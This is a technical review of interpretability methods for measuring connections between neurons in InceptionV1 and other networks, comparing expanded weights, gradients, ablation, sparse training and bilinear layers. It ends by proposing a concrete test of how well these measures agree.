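InceptionV1's bottlenecks are structured much like these toy models. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, 192 neurons share a 16-dimensional bottleneck. If each neuron had its own direction of length 1 in the bottleneck, the typical overlap between two directions would be at least 0.24. A later neuron that read in the direction of one earlier neuron would therefore have sizeable expanded weights from many others. For the 3×3 branch, which has a 96-dimensional bottleneck, the lower bound on the typical overlap is only 0.07.

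Superposition would also produce the polysemantic neurons that the circuits researchers found in bottlenecks. A possible example is among the high-low frequency detectors, where compression could explain the surprising expanded weights from conv2d2 181, the texture-contrast detector, to mixed3a 70.

InceptionV1 may have less interference than the toy models. Superposition is most useful for features that are rarely active, and early visual features may not be rare enough. Curve detectors fire at 10% of positions, twice as often as the features in the pentagon, and simpler detectors may fire even more often. A bottleneck could also drop information that its branch doesn't need, as the toy network did when its features were common. Correlated activations, which Szegedy and colleagues expected, would also reduce the need for superposition.

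The bottleneck's ReLU makes the comparison with the toy models less exact. A bottleneck neuron cannot store one feature as positive values and another as negative values, because its output is never negative. Its ReLU can also filter out some interference before the signal reaches the later neuron. An expanded weight leaves out this filtering, so it might include interference that the network removes.

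Neither *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* nor *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports a measurement in InceptionV1. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that many neurons in the network's early layers correspond to single features, so those layers would be a reasonable place to start. For the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, a researcher could check how often the pairs of neurons with the largest expanded weights are active together. An ERA value near zero would suggest that a large positive weight seldom has any effect.

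### Training with few connections

Another approach is to prevent most of the unwanted connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. If one neuron writes to 4 randomly chosen dimensions out of 1,000 and another reads from 4, there is about a 98% chance that they share none, in which case their virtual weight is exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, the two neurons would almost always share some dimensions.

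To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed parts of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts and had a few straightforward connections. But models with fewer connections were less capable, and they were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In a summary, Gao's team at OpenAI called such models extremely expensive to train and said the method is unlikely ever to be a direct way of training the most advanced models.

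Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But some of these circuits did not describe what the full model was doing.

Drori tested the pruning method on completing sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", then on a nonsensical task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy for the nonsensical task, using about 30 neurons and similar units, compared with about 10 for the real task. It had evidently built a circuit for a task the model had never learned.

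Another task required a pronoun that matched the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by detecting the second person's gender and producing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must have used a different method.

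Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The pruning also set removed units to zero. Gao and colleagues instead set them to their average activation, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. Still, the results show that a circuit with few connections can be easy to read and perform well even when the full model uses a different one. Pruning by effectiveness is less prone to this error because it scores each virtual weight in the unpruned model instead of searching for a combination that performs well on one task.

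## Measuring influence directly

Running the network on images takes more computation than multiplying weights, but it keeps the ReLUs. *Visualizing Weights* names three ways to measure influence between distant neurons with this approach: take the gradient on a particular input, find the largest gradient that any input can produce, or factorize the gradients from many inputs to find separate cases. It describes each method in one sentence and leaves the rest for a future article.

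That article doesn't seem to have appeared. Distill's contents page for the circuits thread lists only two later articles, one about network branches and one about banded patterns in final-layer weights. Distill (2021) announced a hiatus five months after *Visualizing Weights* came out, although existing threads could still add articles. Anyone who wants to use the three methods therefore has to work out most of the details from those short descriptions.

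### Gradients of the real network

To find the gradient on one image, a researcher runs the network on it and backpropagates from one later neuron, as for expanded weights but without replacing nonlinear operations with linear ones. If the later neuron is off, its own ReLU makes the gradient zero, so it is better to use the gradient of the neuron's value before the ReLU. This gradient shows how a slight change in each earlier activation would affect that value on that image.

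In the simplified boundary detector, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are a texture neuron's activations on the two sides. The gradient is (1, −1) if the texture is on the left and (−1, 1) if it is on the right. Both gradients show the connection, but the expanded kernel is (0, 0) and misses it.

Unlike an expanded weight, this gradient varies with the later neuron's position. Covering all of mixed3b for one image would take 480 × 28 × 28 = 376,320 backward passes, so a researcher would normally sample positions. A single image may also be unrepresentative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely across inputs.

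The largest achievable gradient shows whether one neuron can ever strongly excite another. Feature visualization can be adapted to search for it by changing an image's pixels to raise the gradient instead of an activation, but the ReLUs make this difficult. The gradient changes only when a gate or a pooling selection switches, so tiny changes to the pixels usually have no effect on it and don't show how to adjust the image. A researcher could replace each ReLU with a smooth function such as $\log(1+e^z)$ during the search, or take the largest gradient in a big sample of photographs.

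Either search can miss the best image, so it gives only a lower limit on the maximum gradient. The sum of the positive path products gives an upper limit. If the best photograph found produces a gradient of 7 and the positive products add up to 40, the true maximum is between 7 and 40.

Narrowing that gap would take a proof about every possible image. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares proof with sampling on the related problem of whether a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for all inputs in a small neighbourhood. The proofs took longer, but every circuit found with them met this requirement. Circuits chosen by sampling were about the same size but met it much less often. A maximum gradient estimated from samples could be similarly unreliable. Even the exact maximum wouldn't show how often the gradient comes near it on real photographs.

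Factorizing gradients addresses the question of frequency. For one later neuron, a researcher collects the gradient $G_n$ on each image $n$ and approximates all of them with a few patterns:

$$G_n[i,p,q] \approx \sum_c m_{nc}\,s_c[i,p,q].$$

Here, $s_c$ is a pattern of influence over the earlier neurons and positions, and the nonnegative number $m_{nc}$ measures how strongly image $n$ shows that pattern. For the boundary detector, half the gradients might be (1, −1) and half (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0), but a factorization with two patterns recovers both cases and shows which images belong to each. If $m_{nc}$ could be negative, the single pattern (1, −1) would fit every image, with $m_{nc} = -1$ for half of them.

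The method needs one backward pass per image and a lot of memory. If neuron 345 is in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, its gradient with respect to conv2d2 has 19 × 19 × 192 = 69,312 entries, and 10,000 images produce about 693 million numbers. The researcher also has to choose the number of patterns in advance.

### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a neuron in a convolutional network, a researcher sets its activation to zero at every position and reruns the layers after it. Activation patching is similar, but uses the neuron's activation from another input instead of zero.

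The replacement matters a great deal. Suppose a later neuron computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and the earlier neuron's activation $x$ is 3, so that $y$ is 1:

| Replacement for $x$ | New value of $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2.5, its average over many images | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6, its activation on another image | 4 | +3 |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that such choices can change which circuit a researcher finds for the same model and task. Zero is a fairly natural replacement in InceptionV1, since many neurons are off at most positions. With patching, a researcher can ask a more specific question if the two images differ in only one respect. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) make such pairs by cutting the object out of a photograph and filling in the gap.

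Replacing a neuron's activation everywhere measures its total effect through all paths, so it is the right comparison for an expanded weight, which adds up those paths. A virtual weight covers only one path, so testing it requires patching a single connection, which means the later component receives the replacement while every other component still receives the original activation.

Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) applies this test to one connection at a time. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains that ACDC removes a connection if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. Testing every connection separately is slow, so edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient at the original input.

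Gradients take less computation than ablation when the researcher wants the effect on a single output. For pairs of neurons in two layers, ablation can be just as practical. Ablating one earlier neuron at every position shows its effect on all the later neurons, so 192 ablations per image cover every pair between conv2d2 and mixed3b. Ablating each position separately would take 56 × 56 × 192 = 602,112 ablations per image.

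### When gradients and ablation disagree

A common shortcut is to estimate the effect of ablating a neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient. In the example above, the gradient at $x = 3$ is 1, so the estimate is 3, but setting $x$ to zero lowers $y$ by only 1. The estimate is too large because it applies the gradient at $x = 3$ all the way down to $x = 0$, although $y$ stops falling at $x = 2$, where the gate switches off.

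A gradient-based estimate of influence can also be too low. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ saturates, rising to 1 and staying there. At $x = 3$ its gradient is 0, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1.

Integrated gradients correct both errors by averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two values of $x$. In each example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives 1, which matches ablation. In practice, the average uses a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 give an estimate of 1.2 for both functions.

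One version of edge attribution patching uses integrated gradients, computed along a straight line. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces that line with a path meant to avoid saturated regions. This takes roughly twice as much computation for the same number of steps, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software library for finding circuits.

Ablation isn't always the better measure, because neurons can act together. Suppose $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 1. Removing either one lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, so ablation attributes the whole output to each. Integrated gradients along a line that changes both together attribute 0.5 to each. If instead $y = \min(a+b, 1)$, removing either one leaves $y$ at 1 but removing both lowers it to 0, so ablating neurons one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

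### Experiments on convolutional networks

Researchers have compared gradient scores with raw weights in InceptionV1, but not with expanded weights. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, tried to preserve one neuron's activations while removing most of the kernels that lead to it. Their four ImageNet-trained networks were AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and an Inception network, for which they cite the original InceptionV1 paper.

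Their most successful rule, ActGrad, scores a kernel by the activations it contributes to the next layer and the target neuron's gradient with respect to those contributions:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\left|\,a(x,y)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(x,y)}\right|.$$

Here, $a(x,y)$ is the kernel's contribution at one position, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $f$ is the target. The formula applies the activation-times-gradient estimate of ablation to kernels. A second rule, SNIP, uses weights in place of activations. FORCE removes kernels over ten rounds and recomputes SNIP scores in each, because removing some kernels can change the importance of the rest. The baseline is the average absolute weight in each kernel.

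For each network, Hamblin and colleagues selected 60 neurons from the third convolutional layer onwards and scored the kernels on 2,000 images. They then kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and measured how closely each neuron's activations correlated with the originals. The three gradient-based rules performed about equally well, and all beat the baseline, even in a version of AlexNet trained to have many kernels close to zero. For one AlexNet neuron, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals.

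This is good evidence that a kernel's size is a poor guide to its importance, but weaker evidence about expanded weights. The baseline scores each kernel alone, so a large kernel ranks highly even if the neuron it feeds has almost no connection to the target. Multiplying the weights along the rest of the path would lower that kernel's score, so expanded weights might do considerably better than this baseline.

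Hamblin and colleagues also looked for separate cases, as factorizing gradients aims to do. One neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. They scored its kernels on each group of images separately and obtained two smaller circuits. As they removed more kernels, each circuit stopped responding to the other group well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits seemed to share their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. When they instead divided the same images at random, the two circuits overlapped heavily and preserved the responses to both halves, so the separation is unlikely to be an accident of pruning. However, they had to group the images before scoring, whereas a factorization would find the groups from the gradients.

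In the more recent *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) score connections by ablation. They set one neuron to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer they study falls. They count any rise as zero, so their scores leave out inhibition. They also require connected neurons to respond strongly to many of the same images. In ResNet50, ablating the neurons in the resulting circuits reduced the average logit on 100 test images from 17.17 to 6.41. Ablating the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 15.66.

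Kwon and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier method by Rajaram and colleagues that multiplies activations by gradients. When they removed connections from the last block of ResNet50 in order of importance, performance fell slightly faster with the gradient method. The method that takes less computation was therefore at least as good at ranking these connections, although the two methods differ in other ways. The comparison did not include raw weights.

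Few vision experiments since then have examined connections between individual neurons in distant layers. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) measures contributions between clusters of activations, rather than individual neurons, in any layers a user selects. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* describes ablating a feature and finding what changes most in the next layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies edge attribution patching to a six-layer convolutional network that reconstructs small images, but it scores connections between whole layers. Žukowska et al. patch connections in vision transformers and note that the earlier vision methods they discuss score neurons or features rather than connections.

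The choice of images can also affect the results. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rank the channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 using images of one concept, such as crocodiles. Swapping a few images can change which channels rank highly. They therefore repeat the ranking on many random subsets and keep only the channels that consistently rank highly. On images unlike those used for the ranking, this improved the circuits' accuracy by up to 56% with up to 41% fewer neurons.

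### Two ways to make the product exact

One way is to hold InceptionV1's gates and pooling selections fixed at their values for one image. Leaving out positions, a later neuron's input is then exactly

$$z_j = c_j + \sum_i a_i\,G[i,j],$$

where $G$ is the gradient on that image and $c_j$ collects the biases along the active paths. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ at $x = 3$, this divides the output of 1 into 3 from $x$ and −2 from the bias. The activation-times-gradient value of 3 is therefore an exact account of what $x$ contributes while the gate stays on. It goes wrong only as a prediction of what happens when $x$ disappears and the gate switches off.

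Attribution graphs apply the same idea to language models. Anthropic researchers replace the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoder features and fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values for one text. The strength of a connection between two active features is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weights along the fixed routes between them. The connections into a feature, plus the contributions from tokens, biases and the transcoder's errors, add up to its input.

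An attribution graph applies only to the text it was built for. It doesn't show why attention went to a particular token. It also leaves out features that inhibition switched off, even if that inhibition was essential to the model's answer.

The other approach is to build networks whose weights remain exact for every input. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers, which replace the activation function with a multiplication:

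$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, $x^TBx$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix. The layer has no gates, so $B$ describes it completely even though the layer isn't linear.

A bilinear boundary detector could compute the square of $h_1-h_2$ instead of the absolute difference. Its matrix would be

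$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries show that texture on either side excites the detector, but texture on both sides inhibits it. The output is 25 for activations of (5, 0) or (0, 5), and 0 for (5, 5). The weights show both effects, but the effects cancel in an expanded kernel.

Real layers have far larger matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, simplify them by rewriting each output as

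$$x^TBx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where the directions $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $B$ and the numbers $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. The boundary detector needs only one direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with an eigenvalue of 2. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important directions resembled pen strokes, and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by just 0.01%. The researchers also used these directions to design changes that made the classifier misread digits, without running it on any images.

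In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". Two directions gave a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the circuit's output feature. But they chose this example by hand. In deep models, they needed sparse autoencoders to supply meaningful outputs to study, so their analysis of those models still depended on data.

Bilinear layers appear to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues report equal loss for the same training time and slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Existing models would need retraining, although *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can turn the language model TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear variant.

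The larger problem is depth. A bilinear layer with 192 inputs has 18,528 distinct pairs of inputs for each output, counting each input paired with itself. Two such layers in a row give products of four inputs, of which there are about 58 million. The weights are still exact, but there are too many to read without further simplification.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the method to a convolutional network called IMPALA, which chooses an agent's actions. The bilinear version performed about as well as the original and sometimes better. The paper leaves interactions across several layers for future work. It also does not cover batch normalization or pooling, so InceptionV1's max pooling would need a separate solution.

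### A direct test in InceptionV1

None of this settles how often expanded weights are wrong in InceptionV1 itself. A direct test would compare them with average gradients and ablation effects for many pairs of neurons, but no published test of this kind has been found. Hamblin and colleagues' experiment is the closest, but it ranks individual kernels.

A good first test would use conv2d2 and mixed3b, which have 192 × 480 = 92,160 pairs of neurons between them. On 2,000 images, ablating each conv2d2 neuron would take 384,000 partial runs of the network. Measuring each mixed3b neuron's gradient at one random position per image would take 960,000 backward passes. This is probably manageable on a single graphics processor, and Hamblin and colleagues used only one. The test should use the original TensorFlow weights, because Gorton found that a small difference in normalization changed the behaviour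 of a copy of the network.

For each pair, the researcher would record the average gradient and the average absolute gradient. If the first is small and the second is large, the pair has positive and negative effects that cancel. Pairs ending at neuron 345, the boundary detector, should show this pattern. The expanded weights to neuron 208, the black-and-white detector, should agree with the average gradient much better than those to neuron 345 do.

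Ablation removes a neuron at every position, so comparing it with the expanded kernel takes one more step. To predict the effect of ablation, the researcher adds up the kernel's entries and multiplies the sum by the earlier neuron's average activation. If the entries add up to 4 and the average activation is 0.5, ablation should lower the later neuron's input by 2. Here too, the researcher should record both the average change and the average absolute change.

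The researcher could measure agreement by the share of pairs with the correct sign and by how many of the 20 strongest inputs to each later neuron the two methods have in common. Two random lists of 20 from 192 neurons would share about two. To allow for sampling error, the researcher could compare average gradients from two halves of the images. If the two halves share only 15 of their top 20 inputs, expanded weights that share 14 with the average gradients agree nearly as well as the data allow.

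Repeating the test between other layers would show how agreement changes with distance. The shortest case runs from the pooled conv2d2 activations through a single bottleneck to mixed3a, and a longer one runs from conv2d1 to mixed3b. Each comparison should include expanded weights corrected for firing rates. If the correction removes most of the errors, unequal firing rates are their main cause; otherwise, max pooling and gates that depend on each other are likelier causes.
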